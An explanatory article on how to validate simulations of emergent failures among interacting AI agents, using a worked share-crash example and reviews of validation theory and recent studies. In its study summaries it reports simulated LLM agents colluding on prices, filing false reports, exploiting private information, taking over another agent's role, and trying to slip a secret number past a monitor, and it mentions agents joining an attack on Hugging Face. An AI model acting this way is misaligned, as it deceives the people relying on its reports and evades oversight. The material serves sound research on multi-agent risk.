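# Validating simulations of emergent failures that have never occurred

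## What it means to validate a simulation of a failure nobody has seen

Companies and public bodies are using AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps and take actions with little human supervision. These agents increasingly interact with one another, and researchers use computer simulations to study how a large group of them might go wrong. Some of the simulated failures have never happened in the real world. Validating a model means gathering evidence that it is good enough for a stated use, and modellers normally do this by comparing its output with past events. When there are no past events to compare it with, they have to find other evidence and decide how much is enough.

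An emergent interaction failure is a harmful outcome that systems produce by acting on one another and that tests of each system alone would not show. In an invented example, fifty trading agents own the same share, and each sells once the price has fallen by a set amount since the morning, to limit its losses. The most cautious agent sells at a fall of 3.0%, the next at 3.2%, and so on up to 12.8%. Each sale lowers the price by a further 0.2 points. When bad news takes 3% off the price, the first agent sells, which brings the fall to 3.2% and triggers the second. The selling continues until all fifty have sold and the price is down 13%. A test of any one agent would have shown it behaving sensibly, selling once and barely moving the price. If each sale had lowered the price by only 0.1 points, the fall would have stopped at 3.1%.

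In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can emerge that no single organisation's controls can reach. Testing practice has not caught up with such failures. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers in *Beyond Component Testing* and found that classical software testing lets engineers infer that a whole system is sound from sound parts and a limited set of joint tests. Agents, however, often fail because of how planning, memory, tools, users and other agents combine.

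### Where the simulated behaviour comes from

A simulation's target system is the real system it is meant to represent. An agent-based model computes the behaviour of many separate actors, and the overall outcome follows from their interaction. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, define such a model exactly. Each of N agents has a state that changes over time and attributes that stay fixed. The system as a whole has shared variables and constant parameters, written θ. The model specifies a probability distribution for the next value of every state and shared variable, given all the past values, the attributes and θ. In the share example, an agent's state is whether it still owns the share, its attribute is its selling limit, the shared variable is the price, and θ is the amount by which one sale moves the price.

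Agent-based models differ in where the agents' behaviour comes from. In some, the modeller writes the rule, so anyone can read it and dispute it. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation, for example, each household decides whether to move by comparing the share of its neighbours who are of its own race with a tolerance threshold.

Other modellers let the agents learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The modeller supplies a goal, such as profit, and a list of possible actions. Each agent tries actions, records how well each one served the goal, and increasingly favours those that did better. Nobody writes the rule that an agent ends up following, and that rule depends partly on what the other agents did while it learned.

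The newest approach puts LLM agents into an artificial environment, such as a made-up market or social network. An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools and memory so that it can take actions. Reid and colleagues describe it as working in a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. Modellers can combine LLM agents with written rules. In the simulation that *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes, LLMs make only strategic decisions, such as how to allocate investment, and fixed rules run the market and keep the score. A large attraction of LLM agents is that the simulated agent can run on the same model as the deployed one, but they are harder to examine. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) notes that their decision mechanism is in model weights, which nobody can read as they would a rule, and that small changes in the wording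 of an instruction can change what an LLM does.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification and calibration have separate meanings, although many writers swap them. Verification is checking that the program computes what its author specified. In a share-market simulation, a programmer would confirm that an agent with a 3.2% limit does sell at 3.2%, and that the program measures the fall from the morning price and not from the previous day's close. Calibration is choosing the model's parameter values so that its output matches known data. The modeller would adjust how far one sale moves the price until the simulated price moves resembled recorded ones.

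Validating a simulation means checking whether its results are good enough for the job. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) ties the required accuracy to the model's intended use and calls for naming the quantity being predicted. An engineering model may predict the average stress in a component well and the maximum stress badly, so no single statement of accuracy covers both. Likewise, a market model may reproduce the ordinary daily volume of trade and be useless for predicting the depth of a crash.

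### The usual test, and what goes missing without it

The usual test, comparing predictions with what happened, is easiest in weather forecasting because there are thousands of days to compare. The National Research Council compares two ways of predicting the next day's maximum temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. Repeating today's temperature gives a forecast within 14°F of the truth 90% of the time. The National Weather Service, which uses computer models and more data, gets within 6°F equally often.

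A failure that has never occurred provides no such days, so the first check the modeller loses is the one on the mechanism. Suppose the share in the example has never fallen 3% in a day, so no agent has ever sold. A model in which each sale moves the price by 0.2 points and one in which it moves the price by 0.1 points both reproduce that history perfectly, but after bad news the first predicts a 13% fall and the second a 3.1% fall. The modeller can measure the effect of ordinary sales on calm days, but buyers who are present on those days may stay away when the price is dropping. A regime is a range of conditions within which the same mechanisms govern a system's behaviour, and a falling market may be in a different regime from a calm one.

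The National Research Council calls a prediction under new, untested conditions extrapolative, and illustrates it with dropped balls. Experimenters time a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball from heights of up to 60 metres, fit a model of gravity and air resistance, and then predict the fall of a softball from 100 metres. They have never dropped a softball, or anything from that height. The softball lies between the other balls in size and density, which gives the prediction some support, but its surface may differ in ways that the model ignores. The committee considers how far to widen the uncertainty for this an open question, even though the physics of falling balls is well understood.

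The base rate, the frequency with which the event happens, is also unknown. Twenty years without a crash of a given type do not establish that such crashes are rare. If the chance were 14% every year, independently, a run of twenty quiet years would still occur about one time in twenty. This calculation also assumes that the years are alike, which they are not if AI agents began trading in the last two.

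Modellers also cannot count false alarms properly. A weather service can check how many of its storm warnings were not followed by a storm. Every warning from a model of an unseen crash has so far come to nothing, but this would be true of both a worthless model and a sound model of a rare event. Modellers can get some of the missing information by running the simulation on past conditions that did not lead to a crash. Crashes in those runs are evidence against the model, though a model that produces none may still raise false alarms about new conditions.

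Engineers have faced this problem for decades. The National Research Council lists nuclear reactor accidents and large meteor impacts among the rare events for which authorities rely on models despite having little measured data. It suggests using the results to rank threats, then examining the models of the worst ones more closely. It also observes that engineers modeling a spacecraft's heat shield can test the airflow, the radiation and the shield material separately and cheaply, but experiments on the combination are scarce. The parts of the model that describe how these interact are therefore the least well tested. This bears directly on AI agents, because emergent failures arise from the interactions between them.

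When a failure has never been observed, researchers may test whatever is easy to compare, and a simulation can pass such a test with the mechanism of interest entirely wrong. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling* (2025), a critical review, reports that researchers who build simulated social networks usually want to learn how a platform's design changes the way people treat one another, but often validate the model by checking whether the simulated posts superficially resemble real ones. Some ask an LLM to rate its own believability.

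### Why no model of an open system can be proved true

The best-known statement of the limits of validation comes from earth science. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody could justify calling such models "verified" or "validated". Official bodies were then using those words for some of the groundwater and rock chemistry models that supported decisions on nuclear waste, including the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

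Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a proof in symbolic logic, everything relevant is inside the system and known. Natural systems are open. Their example is a person who promises to stay home and work on a paper if it rains. It rains, but a friend finds that she has gone out because her mother has died. The promise was sincere but incomplete, because it did not allow for outside events. Models of nature are incomplete in the same way, because modellers know the inputs only in part, average over fine detail, and rely on measurements that themselves depend on assumptions.

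A model can match the data for reasons unconnected with its being right. If a woman says she will stay home when it rains, a friend who finds her at home cannot conclude that it is raining, since she may have stayed in on a sunny day. More than one model can produce the same output, which modellers call equifinality, and two mistakes in one model can cancel without anyone noticing. Oreskes and colleagues are sceptical even of the common precaution of calibrating on half the data and testing on the rest. They observe that the model nearly always needs more adjustment to fit the second half, so the test turns into further calibration, an outcome they call "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater predictions after the fact. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, usually because the modellers had misconceived the system or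 had not foreseen a change in it.

In a single sentence they extend the conclusion to many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models. A market full of AI agents is at least as open a system as an aquifer, because firms replace the agents and regulators change the rules.

On their account, a model can still be confirmed, but only partially. The more numerous and varied the observations that agree with it, the more likely its basic conception is to be sound. Suppose a modeller gives her model a one in five chance of having the right mechanism, then runs a test that a right model would pass 90% of the time and a wrong one 45% of the time. If the model passes, the chance rises to one in three, and a second, independent pass on such a test raises it to one in two. A test that right and wrong models pass equally often leaves the chance at one in five, however good the match looks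 on a graph. Validation without a past case is therefore still worth doing, because phenomena other than the failure itself can provide tests that a wrong model would probably fail. A model that does badly on these tests loses credibility, even though the modeller may not know which assumption is at fault.

Not everyone accepts these objections to the word "validation". *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) found that some authors considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and some thought models could only be invalidated. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Oreskes and colleagues objected to the idea that a validated model shows how the world really works, but validation can also mean only that a model is fit for a stated use. A group at Sandia National Laboratories had proposed a definition like this, where the stated use was compliance with federal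 regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. Their objection is fair, and it means someone has to set the standard in advance and defend it, but it isn't a reason to give up on testing.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone deciding whether to act on a simulated failure can make two mistakes. One is to act on an artefact, an outcome that results from the program or its assumptions and would never occur in the target system. Suppose the true effect of a sale is 0.1 points, but a regulator relies on the model that assumes 0.2 and forces the fifty agents to delay their selling. Their owners then lose money on every bad day to prevent a crash that would not have happened. The other mistake is to ignore a correct warning. If the true effect is 0.2 points and the regulator dismisses the simulation because no such crash is on record, nothing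 will be in place to stop the 13% fall.

Demanding more evidence before acting makes false alarms rarer but missed failures more common. Better evidence can reduce both, but gathering it takes time, during which more agents go into service. Incentives can also bias validation. Oreskes and colleagues observed that "verify" and "validate" are affirmative words, which encourage the modeller to claim a positive result, and they advised being suspicious of any request to validate a conclusion already reached. That caution applies both to a firm that wants its agents declared safe and to a researcher whose paper is more interesting if the crash is real.

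### The record in late 2026

Harmful coordination among AI agents is already on record. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports outside investigators' estimate that about 700 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By October, US authorities were asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down autonomous agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

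Public reporting up to late November 2026 attributes no sector-wide failure to AI agents acting on one another. The nearest candidates were that month's outages, which hit Microsoft 365, US air traffic control and several banks within a few days. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause, and that the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spoke of "zero evidence of anything AI-related". The FAA's early findings pointed to telecommunications equipment that became unstable under about a thousand connection attempts every four to five seconds.

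The Microsoft outage nonetheless followed the same pattern as the share example. A software defect had gone unnoticed in the company's gateway servers since July. A routine transfer of traffic then added load while about 14% of capacity was already out of service. As servers stopped responding, the system redirected their traffic to the remaining ones. That is a sensible response to one broken machine, but here it spread the disruption until more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Ordinary software can fail through interaction without any AI agents.

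AI may still have contributed indirectly to some of the outages. TechCentral.ie's *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (2026) cites specialists who think AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that companies rush out fixes without enough testing. A simulation of interacting agents would not be the tool to study this effect on engineers' workload. The findings are also provisional. Microsoft labelled its report preliminary, and all thirteen Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee have demanded answers on the root cause of the flight stoppage.

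## Decide what the simulation is being asked to show

A researcher who shows a regulator the simulated 13% crash might mean only that such a crash could happen, or she might mean that it has a 5% chance of happening next year. These statements need very different evidence, so she has to say which one she is making before anyone can judge whether her simulation is good enough. Claims about a simulated failure fall into five main kinds, listed here roughly from the least demanding to the most:

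1. The failure is possible.
2. A particular mechanism produces it.
3. It occurs under particular conditions.
4. A particular remedy reduces it.
5. It has a particular probability.

### What would support or refute each claim

To show that a failure is possible, the researcher needs one run in which it occurs, a check that no programming error caused it, and some reason to think the target system could have the features that led to it. A fact about the target system that rules out the failure would refute the claim, but further runs without the failure would not, because the next run might produce it. For example, if the exchange stops trading in a share for the day once its price has fallen 10%, the price cannot fall 13% in a day, whatever the fifty agents do.

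A claim about a mechanism requires an experiment on the simulation. In the share example, the proposed mechanism is that each sale lowers the price enough to make the next agent sell. The researcher can rerun the program with sales that don't affect the price and everything else unchanged. If her explanation is right, the price should fall by only 3%. If it still falls by 13%, something else is causing the crash. To claim that the mechanism would operate in the real market, she also needs evidence that real agents have selling limits and that their sales move the price.

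Claims about conditions are easy to overstate. Suppose she says that a long chain of sales can develop only if each sale takes at least 0.2 points off the price, because the agents' limits are 0.2 points apart. The runs support this when bad news takes 3% off the price. At 0.15 points per sale, only the first agent sells and the fall stops at 3.15%. But if the bad news takes 5% off, eleven agents sell at once, their sales trigger others, and the selling ends only when 41 agents have sold and the price is down 11.15%. That one run refutes her claim. To support a corrected version, she would have to vary the size of the initial drop and the effect of each sale together, and include cases where she expects no crash.

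To test a remedy, she compares runs with and without it. Suppose the exchange requires the agents' limits to be at least 0.3 points apart. If a sale moves the price by 0.2 points, bad news that lowers the price by 3% now leads to a total fall of 3.2%, and the second agent, whose limit is 3.3%, does not sell. The claim that the remedy works fails if the crash still happens or returns once people adapt. The last agent now has to wait until the price is down 17.7%, so its owner may tell it to sell as soon as it sees others selling. A claim about a remedy does not always need more evidence than a claim about the conditions for a crash. A trading halt at 10% would cap the day's fall whatever started the selling, so she could have good evidence for it without knowing exactly when a crash begins.

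Estimating a probability requires the most evidence. Suppose similar shares suffer bad news of the necessary size one year in ten, and the researcher thinks a sale is equally likely to move the price by 0.2 points or by 0.1. Her estimate for the 13% crash is therefore 5% a year. Price records can support the one in ten, but the even chance is her judgement, and if she lowered it to one in four, the estimate would fall to 2.5%. One year without a crash is little evidence against a 5% forecast, and nobody has the long series of comparable forecasts that could refute it.

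### Judging a model by its purpose

Matching the evidence to the claim follows a more general view about models. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) proposes testing the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Oreskes and colleagues allowed that observations can partially confirm a model, but Parker objects that the model itself is the wrong thing to confirm. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, and users who hear that a model is "confirmed" may trust results that nobody has tested.

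Parker calls a model adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose, and adequate for a type of use if using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level during a hurricane. The model is adequate for the US National Hurricane Center if forecasters who follow their usual method, in a climate like today's, nearly always predict correctly whether the water will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. Adequacy therefore depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how well the model resembles the coast, so the same model might fail with poorer starting data.

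Climate scientists have judged models by purpose. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave less weight to some models in *CMIP6*, a large collection of climate models that research groups run in a coordinated way, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

Parker suggests indirect tests where a direct one is impossible. Scientists can test a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor by using it to predict the spread of other materials in other places, but success on flat ground only weakly supports using the model for a reactor among hills. She admits that assessors rarely explain how their combined evidence supports their conclusions. One team studying water policy for the Rhine delta, for example, checked its model against past lake levels and asked experts whether the model's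 responses to changes in the dikes were plausible. The team concluded that the model was fit for its purpose without explaining why passing those tests was enough.

The philosopher Joel Katzav thought this uncertainty so serious for climate models that he would judge them only by whether their results are "real possibilities", meaning roughly things we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve than accurate prediction. A researcher who cannot defend a probability can likewise claim only that the failure is possible. But the less people know about a system, the fewer failures they have reason to rule out, so a great many count as possible in a system that nobody understands.

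A separate objection is that the purpose of a result can change after publication. A researcher may run a simulation to see whether agents can collude, but a journalist may then report the share of colluding runs as a risk, and a regulator may put that figure in an impact assessment. Wallis (2026) makes a related point about data in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*. Using an example from research on microbes, she argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good way to evaluate data when the people who generate the data are separate from those who use them.

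This is a serious practical problem, but it does not show that the purpose is irrelevant. On Parker's account, a new user with a new question needs a new assessment, and it's possible that nobody will do one. Researchers can make a missing assessment easier to spot by publishing the exact claim alongside the result, and listing the stronger claims that the runs do not support. The burden should then fall on whoever wants to use the result for more.

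### Influence and consequence

Engineers have turned this way of thinking into procedures. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for assessing computer models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in guidance for manufacturers in November 2023. The FDA's webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024) goes through the steps in that guidance.

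The manufacturer first writes down a question about the real world, as precisely as possible. "Does this implant resist fatigue fracture under the worst loads we expect?" is acceptable, but "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The manufacturer then states the context of use, which is what the model will do in answering the question and what other evidence will contribute. The next step is to rate the risk of relying on the model, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with laboratory, animal or clinical results. Decision consequence is the harm that a wrong answer could do, from minor inconvenience to death.

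The two ratings together set how rigorous the evidence has to be. For example, the manufacturer can compare the model with tests on one physical sample, several, or enough for a proper statistical analysis, and a medium risk would justify the middle option. The FDA recommends that manufacturers share their plan with the agency before carrying it out, which makes it harder to lower the bar after seeing the results. Neither document provides a numerical score for the evidence, so the manufacturer has to argue that the evidence is sufficient, and the FDA's reviewers may disagree.

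NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, also combines the influence of the results with the consequence of a wrong decision. Its users rate a simulation from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including validation and the robustness of the results.

Two uses of the share model show how the ratings work. An exchange might use it, along with its own records of trading agents' orders, to choose which agents to watch more closely. The model's influence is then modest, and a mistake wastes some staff time. A regulator might rely on the model alone to ban automatic selling limits. Influence and consequence are then both high, so the regulator needs far stronger evidence that the model is valid than the exchange does, even though the program is the same.

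When a failure has never occurred, the simulation is often the main source of information, so its influence is high even though there is little evidence for it. At the webinar, an FDA team leader said that a manufacturer could in theory win approval for a high-risk device using models alone, but that this would be quite challenging in practice. Decision-makers can make validation easier by finding evidence that does not come from the model, such as measurements of how far real sales move prices. They can also choose a cheaper or more reversible action, which lowers the consequence of being wrong about the crash but may leave people less protected if the crash is real.

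Simulations of LLM agents fall outside the FDA's guidance, which covers models based on physical laws or other known mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine learning. For models that combine the two, the guidance recommends assessing the parts separately as far as possible. Assessing interacting agents separately would leave out their interaction. Researchers can borrow the guidance's reasoning about influence and consequence, but following its procedures would not by itself make a simulation of LLM agents credible.

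### A study of fifteen simulated failures

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated fifteen ways groups of LLM agents might go wrong. For each, they fixed the task, the agents' roles, the order of messages and the measure of failure. They then repeated the simulation, usually under several conditions that differed in one feature, such as a prompt or a fee.

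| Simulated risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Collusion on prices | Prices rose or stayed high in 1 of 5, 0 of 5 and 3 of 5 runs, under three different prompts |
| Monopolising a scarce resource | The first agent in a queue helped the third overtake the second in 4 of 6 runs |
| Avoiding unattractive tasks | The project stayed unfinished in 3 of 3 runs when two of its three tasks paid badly |
| Misreporting information | 72 of 128 reports were false, with some in all 8 runs |
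| Exploiting private information | A supplier who knew the buyer's limit took up to 68% of the gain from the deal |
| Following a wrong majority | The final verdict on a false news story was wrong in 6 of 10 runs |
| Deferring to a wrong authority | The treatment plan was wrong in 10 of 10 runs with an authority label and 0 of 10 without |
| Deadlock without a mediator | 2 of 3 runs stayed near 5 on a 10-point scale of agreement |
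| Clinging to early instructions | 11 of 12 runs failed to change course early |
| Failing to ask for clarification | Agents acted on ambiguous requests in all four test cases, with 3 runs of each |
| Duplicating work | Some overlap appeared in all 18 runs |
| Abandoning an assigned role | 9 of 10 runs with one LLM, 0 of 10 with another |
| Overusing a shared resource | Requests exceeded capacity under all three prompts |
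| Sending hidden messages | 0 of 10 runs |
| Distorting a message as it passes along | Average distortion of 5.7 to 7.3 out of 10 for five products |

The study provides good evidence that most of these failures are possible in the settings the team built. The clarification test is especially relevant to emergent failure because a test of GPT-4o alone would have missed the problem. The model asked what the user meant when it handled an ambiguous request alone, but not when it worked in a chain with other agents. The study doesn't establish whether deployed agents would behave the same way.

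The evidence about mechanisms is much more uneven. The strongest comes from the test of deference to authority, in which five agents pass a medical case down a line. One recommends the treatment that clinical guidelines support. The next, prompted to play a biased senior clinician, recommends a worse one. In half of the runs, the team told the last two agents that this clinician was highly experienced, while warning them that authorities can be wrong. All ten of those runs ended with the worse treatment, and none of the other ten did. If the description of the clinician made no difference, the chance that all ten wrong decisions would fall in the runs that included it is about one in 185,000.

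The collusion test provides less evidence about why the failure happened. Three sellers offered the same product, which cost each of them 10 to supply, over ten rounds. In each round they posted prices and sent one another short messages, and the cheapest seller won the sale. The team counted a run as collusive if prices trended upwards or if the sale price stayed at 15 or more. Its formal definition of collusion also requires the other sellers to respond to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable. The price measure does not test for this, and sellers who never thought of undercutting could produce the same prices.

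The runs also don't establish what effect the prompts had. Three of the five runs were collusive when the agents had a patient, long-term persona, compared with none of the five when they were only advised to value long-term returns. Even if the persona had no effect, all three collusive runs would fall in the persona group by chance one time in twelve.

Claims about which conditions produce a failure depend heavily on the LLM used. In a simulated warehouse, Gemini 2.5 Flash took over another agent's job in nine of ten runs to avoid a penalty for idleness, while GPT-4o mini never did. The hidden-message test, in which one agent tried to get a secret number past a monitor, used only GPT-4o mini. Huang and colleagues conclude that the risk is much lower when agents have no code agreed in advance and face strict monitoring. Ten failed attempts with one LLM are weak evidence for that. Agents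 that succeeded a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about one time in eighteen, and a more capable LLM might do better.

Some of the tests also cover remedies. In one, three agents with conflicting cultural norms had to plan a festival, while a fourth summarised the discussion and scored how close they were to agreement. When the team told the fourth agent to suggest compromises as well, all three runs passed the threshold for agreement. Without mediation, only one run passed it, and only intermittently. The mediator also did the scoring, so part of the improvement may come from it rating its own proposals generously, a possibility that an independent scorer would rule out.

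None of the fifteen results is a probability of failure in deployment. Huang and colleagues write that these behaviours arise "frequently" and are not rare or pathological cases, which is true of their runs. But they chose settings likely to produce the failures, which is a sensible way to look for possible failures but a poor way to estimate how often they happen. In the news test, for instance, seven of the ten agents gathering evidence drew on popular sources that carried the false story.

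The collusion result shows how large the gap is. Collusion occurred in three of five runs, or 60%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 95%. A regulator would also need to know what share of real markets resemble the simulated one, with similar agents, prompts and rules. If the share is 1%, collusion would occur in between 0.15% and 0.95% of markets, and if it is half, the range is 7% to 47%. More runs would narrow the confidence interval, but the regulator would have to find out how firms set up their agents to learn the share of similar markets.

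## Check that the simulated agents behave like the deployed ones

A simulated agent can run on the same LLM as the deployed one, with the same instructions and tools, so a modeller doesn't have to guess at a rule for its behaviour. She still has to guess at its environment, how its tools respond, how long it runs, and the other agents and people it meets. If she gets these wrong, even an exact copy of the agent will face situations that the deployed one never will.

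### What the simulation leaves out

External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, list five simplifications that make testing practical but limit external validity:

- Testing one agent design on its own. If fifty trading agents use the same LLM, they may all misread the same headline in the same way, and a test of one agent cannot show this.
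- Offering fewer tools. An agent that can only buy, sell or wait never has to decide whether to borrow money or cancel an order, and it may decide badly once it can.
- Using toy scenarios. An agent that is greedy in a simple game may not be greedy in a complicated negotiation.
- Keeping runs short. Agents may need many rounds before they start adapting to one another, for example by selling as soon as they see others sell.
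- Tidying the inputs. Real information is often incomplete or badly formatted.

Untidy inputs can have a large effect. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated professional tasks, such as emergency triage and customs processing. On average, nine leading LLMs completed 67.5% of the tasks when the tools worked properly, 62.6% when some tool calls returned visible errors, such as timeouts, and 53.4% when the faulty calls instead returned incomplete or outdated data without any warning. An agent that sees an error knows to try again, but it has to notice incomplete or outdated data for itself.

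The Gradient Institute's guide covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent. In a market, the modeller must also guess which LLMs and instructions other firms use, and how human traders will respond.

Adding detail to a simulation does not necessarily reduce doubt about its validity. Reid and colleagues note that a more complex environment may look more like real systems in general while becoming harder to calibrate to any particular one. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* warns of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment lends credibility to agents whose behaviour nobody has properly checked. For example, a simulated exchange could match orders exactly as the real one does while its traders behave unlike any in the real market.

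### Fix the agent, then reword its prompts

The first step is to record the dated version of the agent's LLM, every prompt, the tools, the memory it carries between steps, and any controls around it, such as spending limits. Reid and colleagues advise configuring simulated agents exactly as their owners will deploy them, because a new tool or a reworded prompt effectively creates a different agent. An update to the LLM does the same, so a firm cannot assume that results for the old version still hold. Modellers usually cannot get this record for other firms' agents, so they have to run several plausible configurations.

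The next step is to reword the prompts without changing their meaning. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, show how much this can matter. They had pairs of LLM agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. Every agent was told that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, but this was written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. They ran each version 30 times. With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted list than with the paragraph.

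The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2, so a team that had tested only DeepSeek V3.2 would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Some other changes to the GPT-5.2 prompts had less effect. Describing the game in moral terms made agents more cooperative, but changing how the history of play was presented usually changed the cooperation rate by less than 10 points.

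Ye and colleagues were concerned with simulations of people. If simulated people cooperate less because their instructions have bullet points, the result is an artefact. A deployed AI agent, however, does receive its instructions in some format, and if the format changes its behaviour in the simulation, it may well do so in the market too. Sensitivity to wording is therefore no reason to dismiss a simulated failure, but it limits the claim to agents with similar prompts.

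Before the runs, the modeller should decide which rewordings count as equivalent and how large a change would overturn her claim. Otherwise she can dismiss any awkward result by saying the new wording meant something different. Ye and colleagues propose an "audit card" for recording these choices.

Testing every choice would take many runs, since Ye and colleagues list thirteen kinds that researchers could vary. Trying two alternatives for each, one at a time, with four LLMs and 30 runs per setting would take 3,120 runs. This would still miss effects that appear only when choices are combined, which variance-based sensitivity measures can detect. Ye and colleagues accept that no single study can test everything, and recommend starting with the choices closest to the claimed mechanism and reporting which ones remain untested.

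*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* sets four minimum criteria for using LLM agents even to explore ideas. The broad pattern should hold across random seeds, paraphrased prompts, and different LLMs, and evidence should be able to refute it. Requiring the pattern to hold across LLMs is too strict for some claims about AI agents. If all fifty deployed trading agents run on GPT-5.2, a crash that happens only with GPT-5.2 still matters. Claims about LLM agents in general do need to be tested on several LLMs.

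### Swap the environment simulator

In some simulations, an LLM also simulates the environment. When an agent calls a tool, such as to ask which hospital rooms are free, a second LLM reads a description of the hospital and the events so far, then makes up a plausible reply. Hu and colleagues used this method because most of the jobs they wanted to test have no public test system. But the second LLM can make mistakes too, and one way to find them is to replace it with a different LLM.

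Hu and colleagues ran eight agents on 382 tasks with three different LLMs simulating the environment. Results were similar with two of them. The agents completed an average of 67.9% of the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus, and these two simulators agreed on which agent was better in 24 of the 28 pairs. With GPT-5.2 as the environment, the average fell to 29.3%, even though GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents. The transcripts show some of the reasons. As the environment, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms in an emergency department, left the only suitable specialist off a staff list, and rejected a product return as too late when the task had no such rule. In each case, the agent acted sensibly on what it was told but failed the task.

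Agreement on rankings is a weak test of a simulator used to study failures. Even with GPT-5.2 as the environment, 21 of the 28 pairs had the same order as with Gemini 3 Flash, counting a tie as a disagreement. Two random rankings would agree on 14 pairs on average. A poor simulator can therefore preserve much of the ranking while cutting the success rate by more than half. Claims about failure usually depend on how often and why agents fail, so modellers should compare both under each simulator.

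The comparison was not entirely fair to GPT-5.2. Hu and colleagues had built the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the environment and removed those that agents could not solve there, which put any other simulator at a disadvantage.

Their tasks also involved one agent at a time, and a simulator's mistakes could do more damage with many agents. If an LLM simulating the stock exchange misstated a price, all fifty trading agents might react at once, and the result would look like an emergent failure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these simulators imitate how a field works but make up the specific data, and they recommend using real environments when exact numbers matter. In a market simulation, ordinary code can track prices and trades, so there is little reason to use an LLM for that.

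Modellers should also vary the settings of the environment. In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues simulated 100 social media users who disagreed about regulating AI. Showing each user ten posts instead of five raised the share of interactions that were between users on the same side from 54.2% to 56.8%. Changing how much the users remembered, or how often they were active, made no detectable difference. Starting with a network in which like-minded users had slightly more links raised the share from 46.2% to 54.2%, making same-side interactions the majority. Ye and colleagues would not count this result against the simulation, because real networks differ in the same way. Researchers should therefore say which kind of network their conclusion applies to.

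### Compare single agents with logs or theory

If an agent is already in service, its logs provide the best comparison. The modeller can give the simulated agent the same information the deployed one received and count how often it takes the same action. Suppose logs show that trading agents sold within a minute of reaching their limit in 80 of 100 cases and waited for human approval in the other 20. A simulation in which they always sell at once would exaggerate the speed of a crash. For an agent not yet in service, a small live trial can supply the logs. But most logs come from ordinary days, so they don't show how the agent behaves in a falling market.

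Many researchers rely on weaker comparisons. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling* reviews 35 papers in which LLM agents stood in for people and classifies them by their main method of validation. In 14 papers, the researchers checked whether the simulation showed well-known social patterns, without measuring how closely it matched them. Twelve relied on the judgement of people or an LLM, twelve used data on human behaviour, and one compared the simulation with similar models. Some papers had more than one main method, so the counts add up to more than 35. In about two thirds of the papers, the main evidence did not include data on human behaviour.

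Such data can reveal errors in a simulation that seems broadly accurate. One simulation in the review, of the discussion site Reddit, reproduced the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike leads others to vote the same way. But the effect was stronger among the LLM agents than among people.

A simulation of AI agents may need simulated people as well, because people trade with the agents and supervise them. Modellers often create these people by describing a personality in a prompt. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, tested whether the agents then behave as described. They had 32 agents trade five US shares at the actual prices of 2024. Every ten trading days, each agent could switch between two styles, one based on price trends and the other on company accounts. The prompts gave each agent some combination of four tendencies from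 behavioural finance:

- loss aversion, which in this test meant keeping the same style after poor returns
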